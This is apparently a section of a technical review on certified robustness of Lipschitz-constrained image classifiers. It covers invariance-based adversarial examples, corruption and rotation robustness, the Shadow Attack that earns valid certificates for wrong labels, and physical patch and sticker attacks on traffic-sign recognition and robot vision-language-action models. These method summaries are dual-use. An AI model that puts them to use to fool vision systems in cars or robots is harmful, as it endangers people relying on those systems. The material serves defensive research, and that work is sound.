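An L_p ball around an image differs in two ways from the set of images with the same meaning. It leaves out most changes that keep the meaning, such as a slight rotation, but this only limits what a certificate covers. If the ball is large enough, it also contains changes that alter the meaning, and a certificate that the network's label stays the same throughout the ball can then prove that the network mislabels some image in it.

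An L_p distance treats all pixels alike, but people rely on some much more than others, such as those along an object's edges (Borji, 2022, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*).

### How little a certified ball contains

The usual certified radius on CIFAR-10 is an L2 distance of 36/255. If we brighten all 3,072 values of an image equally, we reach this radius at

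36 / √3072 ≈ 0.65 grey levels out of 255.

A 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1 allows a uniform shift of up to 255/√150528, or 0.66 grey levels. Brightening a whole photograph by one level therefore takes it outside either ball.

Shifting an image usually changes it far more. Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white. Shifting the edge by one pixel changes 32 pixels, or 96 values, by the full range. The L2 distance is √96 ≈ 9.8, about 69 times the certified radius. Even if the two halves were greys only four levels apart, the shifted image would still be outside the ball.

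*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) compared every CIFAR-10 test image with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy. No copy was within the usual attack limits in L1, L2 or L-infinity distance, although people would see each pair as showing the same thing. L_p certificates therefore don't cover such copies, and networks often misclassify them.

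L_p distances don't match what people can notice either. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports a 2019 behavioural experiment in which no pixel distance matched people's judgements of just-noticeable differences. The L3 distance came closest, but with a lot of variation. In the human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers spotted most images perturbed by 4/255 or more, and over 80% at 8/255, the standard L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10. However, people may notice a perturbation that doesn't change what the image shows.

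### Equal distances, different meanings

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows two changes to an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. One has an L2 size of 24.3 and is nearly imperceptible. The other is smaller, at 23.2, but removes the tennis ball and leaves a strawberry. A network that gives the same output for every change up to 24.3 would still classify the strawberry as a tennis ball.

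The example is imperfect because the original photograph contains both objects. Jacobsen and colleagues also don't state the pixel scale, so one can compare the two sizes with each other but not with certified radii. Still, the mismatch has a general cause. L2 distance ignores where the changes are, so changing a 64th of the pixels by some amount has the same L2 size as changing every pixel by an eighth of that amount.

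Under the L-infinity norm, the pattern of the changes matters more than their location. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, although random changes of the same size are meaningless.

They define the true label as the one people would give, and distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. A sensitivity-based adversarial example, the kind discussed in earlier sections, changes the network's prediction but not the true label. An invariance-based one changes the true label but not the prediction.

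### How a certificate can prove a mistake

Suppose a network correctly predicts class y for an image x with a certified radius of r, and another image x*, less than r away from x, belongs to a different class. The certificate guarantees that the network also predicts y for x*, so the network's prediction for x* is wrong.

This argument applies to any valid certificate, including one from a Lipschitz bound. Certified robust accuracy counts x as a success despite the mistake, because it compares predictions only with the label of the original image.

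Changing the radius doesn't fully solve the problem. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest image of another class. A certified radius above ε* guarantees a mistake, while one below ε* leaves out more distant images of the same class, such as a rotated copy, which the network may get wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off.

That name is slightly too strong for what the argument proves. A network that classifies every image correctly makes neither kind of mistake, and its certified radius at x is no larger than ε*. The trade-off limits what an L_p certificate can guarantee, and it becomes harmful when developers train for a radius too large for some images.

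A better distance would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance one could store a single example of each class and correctly label every new image with the class of its nearest example.

### The concentric spheres

An artificial dataset from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) makes both kinds of mistake easy to calculate. Its points lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. A perfect classifier measures the point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15.

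Jacobsen and colleagues studied a classifier in 500 dimensions that ignores the last 10 coordinates. The other 490 hold about 98% of a typical point's squared length, so the length the classifier computes is about 0.99 on the inner sphere and 1.29 on the outer one. With a threshold of about 1.14, it classifies almost every random point correctly.

We can construct an invariance-based adversarial example by taking a point on the inner sphere and stretching only the 10 coordinates the classifier ignores, from a combined length of 0.14 to 0.84. This moves the point to the outer sphere, but the classifier's measurement doesn't change, so it still outputs "inner".

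The ignored coordinates also allow a sensitivity-based attack on the outer sphere. We shrink the 490 measured coordinates until their length is just below 1.14, and stretch the ignored ones to keep the point on the outer sphere. This moves the point by just under 0.5 and changes the classifier's output to "inner". When the attacks must stay on the spheres, each type of attack works on only one sphere, so a developer who tests for one kind of mistake can miss the other.

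A Lipschitz certificate doesn't reveal the defect, because the defective classifier and the perfect one both have a certified radius of about 0.15 at a typical point. For the defective classifier, the length of the 490 coordinates is a 1-Lipschitz function of the point, so the certified radius is the distance from that length to the threshold. Both certificates are valid, and the attacks succeed at distances well beyond that radius.

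The spheres also show that a badly matched distance doesn't make mistakes inevitable. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, while a random outer point and a random inner point are typically only 1.64 apart. Nearest-neighbour classification therefore fails on the outer sphere, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes, but the perfect classifier is still 1-Lipschitz.

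### What people see in altered digits

Jacobsen and colleagues used MNIST digits to find invariance-based examples for real images. For each test image, their program searched the training images of other classes for the closest match, after trying small rotations, shifts, shears and changes in size. It then altered the test image to make it more like that match.

One version limited the L0 distance, the number of changed pixels. It grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some of the clusters, using an image generator to choose the result that looked most like the new digit. Successful changes altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The other version could change every pixel, but each by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

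Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues later added changes of up to 0.4, and one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

| Type of change | Images that people labelled differently |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
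| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The first two figures, 55% and 21%, may be slightly too high. They probably include images where the most common answer changed but fewer than 70% of people agreed on the new label. According to the text of the 2019 paper, only 48 and 14 images out of 100 met its stated rule of at least 70% agreement. People labelled the unaltered digits almost perfectly.

The most important test for certificates used a 2019 network by Zhang and colleagues. Its certificates came from bound propagation rather than a 1-Lipschitz construction, and they proved 87% accuracy on MNIST for L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at this distance, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as chance.

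The certificates were mathematically correct, but a change of 0.4 is large. It can turn black into a grey of 0.4 and white into a grey of 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the contrast. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust on images of two different classes. Yang and colleagues measured a class separation of 0.737, but that doesn't rule out label changes at 0.3 or 0.4, because the altered digits aren't in the dataset.

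The other robust networks in these studies weren't 1-Lipschitz by construction either. Tramèr and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks, two that classify with generative models of each digit, and one that uses a sparse Fourier transform. They judged their robustness by attacks, not certificates. When L0 changes had altered the label people gave, these five networks agreed with people 27% to 58% of the time, compared with 80% for an undefended network.

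That comparison depends on the choice of undefended network. In the 2019 paper, another undefended network scored 54%, about the same as the best robust networks. Tramèr and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they trained networks of the same design against L-infinity attacks of different sizes. The larger the attacks in training, the less often the network's labels for the altered digits matched people's. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 matched people's labels less often than an undefended one.

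The L0 attack changed about 26 pixels by more than 0.5 each, so the altered images were typically at least 2.5 from the originals in L2 distance. The larger of the L2 radii given earlier for certified digit networks was 1.58, so these images don't show that Lipschitz networks make the same mistakes within their usual certified radii.

### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

A network can be too robust and still score well. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so this hardly affects accuracy, and it removes most L-infinity changes below 0.5. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes in a grey just below 0.5. The classifier erases these strokes and still labels the image a 1, although people see a 4.

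Tramèr and colleagues built an artificial dataset to explain why such classifiers also do well on test data. The true label is the sign of one feature, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, which is 1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but almost always matches it in the tidied data that researchers use for training and testing.

A classifier that uses only the second feature is therefore almost always right on this data, even under L-infinity changes of up to 0.99. Its score is that feature, so it is 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity distance. But changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true label but not the classifier's output. MNIST has similar features. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in this dataset, though it is probably a poor guide to handwritten 8s in general.

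More varied training data helps somewhat. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often about the altered images. Networks trained against large L-infinity changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Robust training seems to reduce excessive invariance away from the test images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions. By the same measure, natural images of one class varied in only about 10.

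Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack accepted a lower-dimensional set of images, though even the most robust accepted far more than people would. This is compatible with the MNIST results because a robust network can reject more noise and still ignore an important stroke. Salvatore and colleagues looked at images anywhere in pixel space, while Tramèr and colleagues looked only near real digits.

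### Does this happen at the radii certified for photographs?

The best reply to the MNIST studies is that certified balls around photographs are far too small to include many changes that alter what the image shows. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 grey levels in a single value, or about 7 levels in each colour of ten pixels. On ImageNet, a radius of 1 allows a change of about 15 levels in each colour of a 10-by-10 patch, which is not nearly enough to remove a tennis ball. Exceptions are possible when the label depends on a tiny object.

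Experiments with people support this reply. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks to find image changes that would alter what people see. The 119 participants viewed 224-by-224-pixel images for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine animal categories. At an L2 distance of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, the effect passed 10% at a distance of about 9.

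For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the certified radius is 1. The brief viewing time probably didn't cause the effect, because times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds gave similar results. But Gaziv and colleagues stress that their networks are imperfect guides to human vision, so smaller changes might also work. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, and turning one breed into another may take a smaller change than turning a dog into a bird.

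At the larger distances used to test adversarial training, some images do change label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked images. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class.

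For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers gave the same new label as the network. The benchmark counts these as network errors, although the correct label had arguably changed. A certificate covering such an image would have guaranteed the wrong label. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study is small and the labellers were familiar with the project, so the exact share of invalid images is uncertain.

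In L2, these changes can be about 12 times as large as 36/255, the usual certified radius on CIFAR-10. If changes that large make about 7% of test images invalid, the share at 36/255 is probably much smaller. The comparison isn't exact, because the L2 ball allows larger changes to a few values.

A theorem in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) seems to conflict with this. It applies to every way of sorting images into classes, including labelling by a person. For 224-by-224 colour images with 256 levels per channel, it implies that an L2 change of about 6 can move at least 97% of a class's images out of it, provided the class contains no more than half of all possible images.

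But the theorem covers all possible images, most of which look like static. Even a class of "cat" images could consist mainly of very noisy cats, so the result doesn't imply that clean photographs are this fragile. The changed image may also show nothing recognisable, rather than another object. A distance of 6 is also well above the certified radius of 1.

The evidence suggests that label changes are rare at today's certified radii for photographs and become more common as the radius grows. But none of these experiments searched inside the certified balls of a Lipschitz network. Researchers could settle the question by taking images that such a network certifies and trying to change the label a person would give them without leaving the certified radius. They should use both robust networks and human editors to make the changes, since hand editing raised the success rate on digits from 37%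 to 88%. They should also include pairs of similar classes and repeat the search at larger radii.

They wouldn't need to run the network on the altered images, because the certificate already guarantees its answer. Every image that people labelled differently after the change would count as a proven mistake by the network. If people kept the original label on all 300 randomly chosen images, we could say with 95% confidence that this search can change the human label on less than about 1% of images. A stronger search might change more.

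## How do these networks fare against rotations, colour shifts and corruptions?

Lipschitz-constrained networks are probably more robust than ordinary ones to random noise, but there is little reason to expect the same for rotations, fog or colour shifts. Few studies have tested them directly, so most of the evidence comes from randomised smoothing and adversarially trained networks.

Rotations and colour shifts are semantic perturbations, which keep an image's meaning but can move it a long way in L_p distance. Corruptions are changes that happen without an attacker, such as sensor noise, blur and fog. The usual benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 kinds of corruption to the standard test images at five levels of severity.

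### Tests on Lipschitz networks themselves

The clearest direct test involved a camera system for autonomous ships. In *Lipschitz Constrained Neural Networks for Robust Object Detection at Sea* (2020), Becktor and colleagues added spectral normalisation and the GroupSort activation to RetinaNet, a standard network for locating and naming objects in images. The modified network did better than the original under moderate noise.

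This evidence is encouraging but narrow. According to *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), the ship detector distinguished only two classes in a custom set of maritime images. The corruptions were Gaussian noise and blur, and there were no certificates. Lébé and colleagues know of no Lipschitz-constrained detector earlier than their own, which they tested against L2 attacks rather than corruptions. Adversarial training worked better with their constrained detector than with an ordinary one. On attacks not used to train either detector, the constrained detector's precision score was up to 15 points higher. This shows transfer only between attacks that make small L2 changes.

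Published CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C scores for Lipschitz-constrained classifiers are hard to find. The other results in this section come from other kinds of robust network, and their relevance depends on how similar those networks are to Lipschitz-constrained ones.

### Why noise should be easier than fog

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, or 13 grey levels, to every value in a CIFAR-10 image. The noise has an L2 length of about 0.05 × √3072 = 2.8. This is 20 times the usual certified radius of 0.141, so the certificate doesn't apply.

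But the noise points in a random direction, so very little of it lies along any one direction that affects the scores. If a 1-Lipschitz network's scores are linear, the noise typically changes the gap between two of them by at most √2 × 0.05 = 0.07. An image with a certified radius of 0.141 has a gap of at least 0.2, so almost all of its noisy copies keep the same label.

Brightening every value by 0.05 has the same L2 length of 2.8, but the whole change lies in one direction. If the gap depends on overall brightness, it can change by as much as √2 × 2.8 = 3.9. A network whose output didn't depend on brightness would be unaffected, but a Lipschitz constraint doesn't ensure this. Fog, lower contrast and rotation also change many pixels in a coordinated way.

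Real networks aren't linear, so this argument is only a guide. The constraint still limits how much a score varies between noisy copies. But noise can also shift the average score, and the constraint alone allows a large shift.

### Certified networks on corrupted images

In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), Sun, Mehra and colleagues found this kind of split in networks certified by randomised smoothing. They sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency. High-frequency corruptions, such as noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, alter fine detail. Low-frequency ones, such as fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness and contrast, alter large areas together. Blurs and elastic distortions fall in between.

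The table gives the average certified radius around the test images, with a radius of zero for every wrong prediction. These networks were trained on images with added Gaussian noise.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Medium-frequency corruptions | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 | 0.155 |

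On CIFAR-10, the average radius fell by 6% under high-frequency (noise-like) corruptions and by 35% under low-frequency ones. On ImageNet, it fell by 36% and 74%, respectively.

The average radius can shrink without the classifier making more mistakes. Halving the contrast of two images halves the distance between them, and certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so fog and low contrast tend to shrink L2 radii. Sun and colleagues reply that other robust networks that had no certificates kept high accuracy on all three groups, so the corrupted images weren't too difficult to classify.

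A second experiment avoids the problem with contrast. Sun and colleagues added a single wave pattern with an L2 size of 4 to each CIFAR-10 image. The average radius stayed below 0.3 for broad waves but was much higher for fine ones. The result held for three different training methods for smoothing.

Training on noisy images may explain part of the split. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The noise alters fine detail most, relative to the image, so the network learns to tolerate changes there. Lipschitz networks don't depend on noisy training images, so the split may be smaller for them.

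To cover the other frequencies, Sun and colleagues trained networks on images with random changes across the whole spectrum and rewarded consistent predictions. This raised the average radius under low-frequency corruptions, such as fog, from 0.301 to 0.384 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.155 to 0.239 on ImageNet. The average radius on clean images also rose, to 0.535 on CIFAR-10 and 0.750 on ImageNet. The radius under low-frequency corruptions was therefore still 28% smaller than on clean images for CIFAR-10 and 68% smaller for ImageNet.

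### Robust training can help with noise

Adversarially trained networks are better evidence that robustness to small attacks can carry over to noise, because their training images contain no random noise of this kind. In *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) tested such networks on images with severe Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.25, or 64 grey levels).

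| Test set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | With noise, after adjusting normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 95.2% | 10.9% | 40.1% |
| | L-infinity attacks up to 8/255 | 82.1% | 40.2% | 74.2% |
| | L2 attacks up to 1 | 81.6% | 47.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 75.2% | 11.8% | 31.0% |
| | L-infinity attacks up to 4/255 | 62.8% | 3.9% | 53.4% |
| | L2 attacks up to 3 | 59.8% | 9.8% | 53.7% |

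On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the network trained against L2 attacks classified almost half the noisy images correctly. On ImageNet, adversarial training gave no benefit until the researchers adjusted the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations using averages from clean training images. Noise makes those averages wrong. Recalculating them from noisy images raised the L2-trained network's accuracy from 9.8% to 53.7%, while the ordinary network reached 31.0%.

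Ordinary batch normalisation can stretch distances, so a 1-Lipschitz network can't use it unchanged. Such networks might therefore avoid the problem seen on ImageNet, but this needs testing. Nandy and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Kireev and others in which adversarial training with smaller perturbations improved accuracy on common corruptions. The case for some transfer is therefore fairly good, at least for noise.

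### Searching for the worst rotation and shift

Rotations and shifts in position are a harder test. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) looked for the rotation and shift that would make a network misclassify each image. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each change has three parameters (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), so they could try every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 per image.

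Gradient-based search, the standard method for L_p attacks, works badly here because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and position change. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy only from 92.6% to 62.7%. Picking the worst of ten random changes reduced accuracy to 20.1%, and searching the full grid reduced it to 2.8%. A developer who tried only the gradient method would greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

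The next table shows results for networks trained against L-infinity attacks. It includes results from a similar experiment by Rowe and colleagues, who tried 300 combinations per image.

| Study and test set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, MNIST | ordinary | 99.3% | 26.0% |
| | L-infinity attacks | 98.7% | 1.2% |
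| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| | L-infinity attacks | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| Rowe and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| | L-infinity attacks | 84.9% | 18.5% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | ordinary | 76.0% | 31.4% |

L-infinity training made the MNIST network much less accurate on rotated and shifted images, mainly because of the shifts. With shifts alone, accuracy was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the L-infinity-trained one. With rotations alone, it was 71.0% and 72.0%. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training raised accuracy in one study and lowered it in the other, but left it very low in both.

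Lost pixels at the edges don't explain these failures. When Engstrom and colleagues surrounded the images with enough black space to keep everything in view, the grid search still reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 91.8% to 6.6%.

Training on rotations and shifts worked far better. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues generated ten random versions and trained on the one with the highest loss. Worst-case accuracy rose to 69.2% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 91.3%, and to 52.8% on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 76.1%. Their best results, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, also used a majority vote over several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input.

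### Can robustness to small changes get in the way?

The MNIST result suggests that the two kinds of robustness can conflict. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this conflict is sometimes unavoidable. They adapted the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, described earlier, in which one strong feature and many weak ones indicate the class.

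The earlier example had 10,000 weak features with means of ±0.03 and standard deviations of 1. The strong feature now has a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of a third, and all the features sit on a grid, like pixels. The weak features are interchangeable, so the only important effect of a small rotation or shift is to move the strong feature. If the grid can shift by up to three places in each direction, the strong feature can end up in any of 49 places.

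A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands an L-infinity change of 0.06, but it fails when that feature moves. Averaging the weak features gives a classifier that the move barely affects, but an L-infinity change of 0.06 reverses all their means. Summing the values in all 49 places doesn't solve the problem either, because the strong feature contributes only about 1 to the total, while the other 48 places add random variation of about √48 = 6.9.

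Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If the strong feature can move to N places, the average of the error rates under the two attacks is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error rate of ½, so when N is large, no classifier can do much better than that.

The theorem concerns L-infinity. In this example, the conflict disappears if we measure changes in L2, because reversing the weak features takes a change of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, while reversing the strong feature takes only 2. A classifier built for L2 robustness should therefore rely on the weak features, which also makes it robust to shifts. So the theorem is a poor argument against L2 Lipschitz constraints.

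On real images, the conflict was much milder than in the toy task. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against both L-infinity changes and rotations with shifts, then tested each image with whichever attack worked better. Accuracy under attack was 83.8% on MNIST (98.9% on clean images) and 65.7% on CIFAR-10. Without any conflict, these figures could have reached 91.4% and 71.0%, the accuracies of networks trained and tested on L-infinity changes alone.

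Part of the shortfall may come from the training method. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a program could detect the rotated images and pass them to a network trained on rotations. Tramèr and Boneh note that this would give the best possible average over the two attacks, but their jointly trained network didn't learn to do it.

An attacker can also make both changes to the same image. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker version of each, accuracy fell to 62.6% on MNIST and 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Rowe and colleagues combined them at full strength. A CIFAR-10 network trained on one change at a time had 49.9% accuracy against the more harmful of the two, but 14.3% against the combination. Training that also included combined attacks raised accuracy against the combination to 35.3%, with a clean accuracy of 83.7%.

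Lipschitz networks have an advantage against combined attacks, such as a rotation followed by a small L2 change, because their bound holds at every input. If the network classifies a rotated image correctly with a large enough margin, the certificate also covers small L2 changes to that image. The developer still has to make the network classify rotated images correctly, and checking a list of angles does not prove that it does so at the angles in between.

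### Wrong labels with valid certificates

An attacker can also leave the certified ball by changing an image's colours or shading. An attack by Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changes the colours but keeps the brightness. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, show an example in which removing all the colour was enough to cause a wrong label.

Their own method, the Shadow Attack, is also designed to obtain a certificate for the wrong label. It penalises changes that are rough, that alter the average colour a lot, or that affect red, green and blue differently, but it sets no L_p limit. The resulting changes are mostly smooth lightening and darkening, much like a shadow, and can look natural even when their L2 size is large.

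An ordinary attack can stop just across the decision boundary, where the certified radius is close to zero. The Shadow Attack continues until the surrounding images are misclassified too. Against randomised smoothing, it optimises the wrong label's score over hundreds of noisy copies of the image, so that this label clearly wins the vote. The altered image then receives a valid certificate for the wrong label.

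Ghiasi and colleagues attacked smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, using only images for which the classifiers gave a prediction. The attack succeeded on 98.5% of these images when it changed all three colour channels equally, and on all of them when the changes could differ slightly between channels. With smoothing noise of 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for the attacked images and 0.47 for the originals, so a large radius did not show that an image was unaltered. On ImageNet, where the researchers tried only ten of the possible wrong classes, the attacked images had smaller average radii than the originals at the two higher noise levels (0.64 compared with 1.04 at a noise level of 1).

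They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which trains networks for L-infinity certificates using bound propagation. In the text, they report a success rate of roughly 15% for a certified L-infinity distance of 2/255, but their detailed results imply 46% for small networks and 50% for large ones. At 8/255, the results imply about 33% for both. At that distance, the networks certified the correct label for only 28–29% of unaltered images, so they produced valid certificates for wrong labels on attacked images more often than for correct labels on unaltered ones.

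None of the attacked networks was Lipschitz-constrained, but the same reasoning applies to networks that are. A smoothing certificate is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant (see the section on certificates), and a Lipschitz certificate depends only on the margin at the image the network receives. If an attacker moves the image far enough into the region of a wrong class, the margin there is large and the wrong prediction receives a valid certificate.

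The required distance can be small. Suppose the original image has a certified radius of 0.141 for the correct label, and the attacker wants the same radius for a wrong one. The two images must then be at least 0.282 apart. Lightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 1.3 grey levels is enough to move it that far. Most changes of this size won't alter the predicted label, and the attacker may need a much larger one to get a wrong class. How often this would work against a Lipschitz network is an open question, but the CROWN-IBP results suggest that the success rate could be very different from the near-total success against smoothing.

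## How do these networks fare against physical attacks?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a Lipschitz-constrained network against a physical attack, in which the attacker alters an object or a scene and the change reaches the network through a camera. Lipschitz certificates rarely help against such attacks, because even a small sticker can change an image by far more than the certified radius. The best guarantees against stickers come from a different method, which hides parts of the image in turn.

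### What changes when an attack passes through a camera

A digital attacker can set every pixel of the image file. According to Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, physical attacks are harder because the attacker can alter less of the image and must cope with changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that someone who alters a road sign can't alter the background. A camera may not detect a very faint change, and printers don't reproduce colours exactly.

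*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which studies attacks on robots, uses the usual threat model for a patch, in which the attacker can change a limited region as much as they like. An L_p ball instead limits the size of the change but not its location.

Three studies from 2017 showed that physical attacks can work. In one of them, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph, across 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car driving towards it. However, they knew the classifier's weights and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With partly random cropping, the average success rate was 70%.

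Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed objects that fooled a classifier from many viewpoints. In 100 photographs of a turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It labelled a baseball as espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly in 10. Without the adversarial colouring, it recognised both objects every time.

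*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a printed sticker that fooled image classifiers in many different scenes. One classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. The sticker also fooled a phone app it wasn't designed for, but only when the sticker filled much of the image. Brown and colleagues concluded that defending only against small perturbations is not enough.

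### Tests on commercial cars and robots

Fooling a complete product can be much harder than fooling a classifier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks meant to stop them from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But an attack could succeed every time against certain functions of certain cars.

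Part of the explanation may be that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide the sign, an attack therefore has to work whenever the car could detect it. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments has only a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. An attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there needs to work only once.

The latest results on robots are more worrying. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who see only the beginning of a task before designing a patch. In simulation, 72% to 90% of runs failed when the patch was designed from the first 40 camera frames, depending on the type of task.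 The attack also significantly reduced success rates on real robots. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), every attacked run on a physical robot failed, though this was a small qualitative test. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that a patch designed using one robot-control model also disrupts others.

The robot models in these studies weren't Lipschitz-constrained, and the cars' software is secret. The results therefore show how serious the threat is, but not whether a Lipschitz constraint would reduce it.

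### How large is a patch in L2 distance?

A patch that covers 5% of a 224-by-224 colour image changes about 7,526 of its 150,528 values. If each changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 size of the patch is

0.5 × √7526 ≈ 43.

The usual certified radii are 0.14 and 1, and the change made by the patch is 43 times the larger radius. If each value changes by 0.5, a radius of 1 covers only one altered pixel. It covers the whole patch only if the values change by less than about 3 grey levels out of 255, and a pattern that faint might be lost when the sticker is printed and photographed.

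The Lipschitz bound still holds at a distance of 43. If the network's constant is L, the vector of scores moves by at most 43 × L, and the margin falls by at most √2 times as much. For a 1-Lipschitz network, that is a fall of up to 61, while a certified radius of 1 requires a margin of only 1.41. The bound therefore doesn't rule out the patch changing the label, though it doesn't imply that any patch will. Even at a tenth of the maximum rate, the margin would fall by 6, more than four times the margin needed for a radius of 1.

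Training for a certified radius of 43 wouldn't be a good solution either, because a ball that large also contains many changes that should alter the label. In the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues described earlier, a change with an L2 size of 30 was usually enough to stop people from recognising the original animal.

### A Lipschitz-constrained object detector

The closest thing to a relevant test is of LipSSD, a detector by Lébé and colleagues from July 2026. Unlike a classifier, a detector has to find each object and draw a box around it, which is closer to what a car needs. LipSSD adapts SSD, a standard detector, to use orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort activations. The part that predicts classes is Lipschitz-constrained, but the last part, which predicts boxes, isn't, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous quantities such as coordinates.

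A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies each convolution's output by a factor that depends on the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. This raises the Lipschitz constant but improves performance on clean images.

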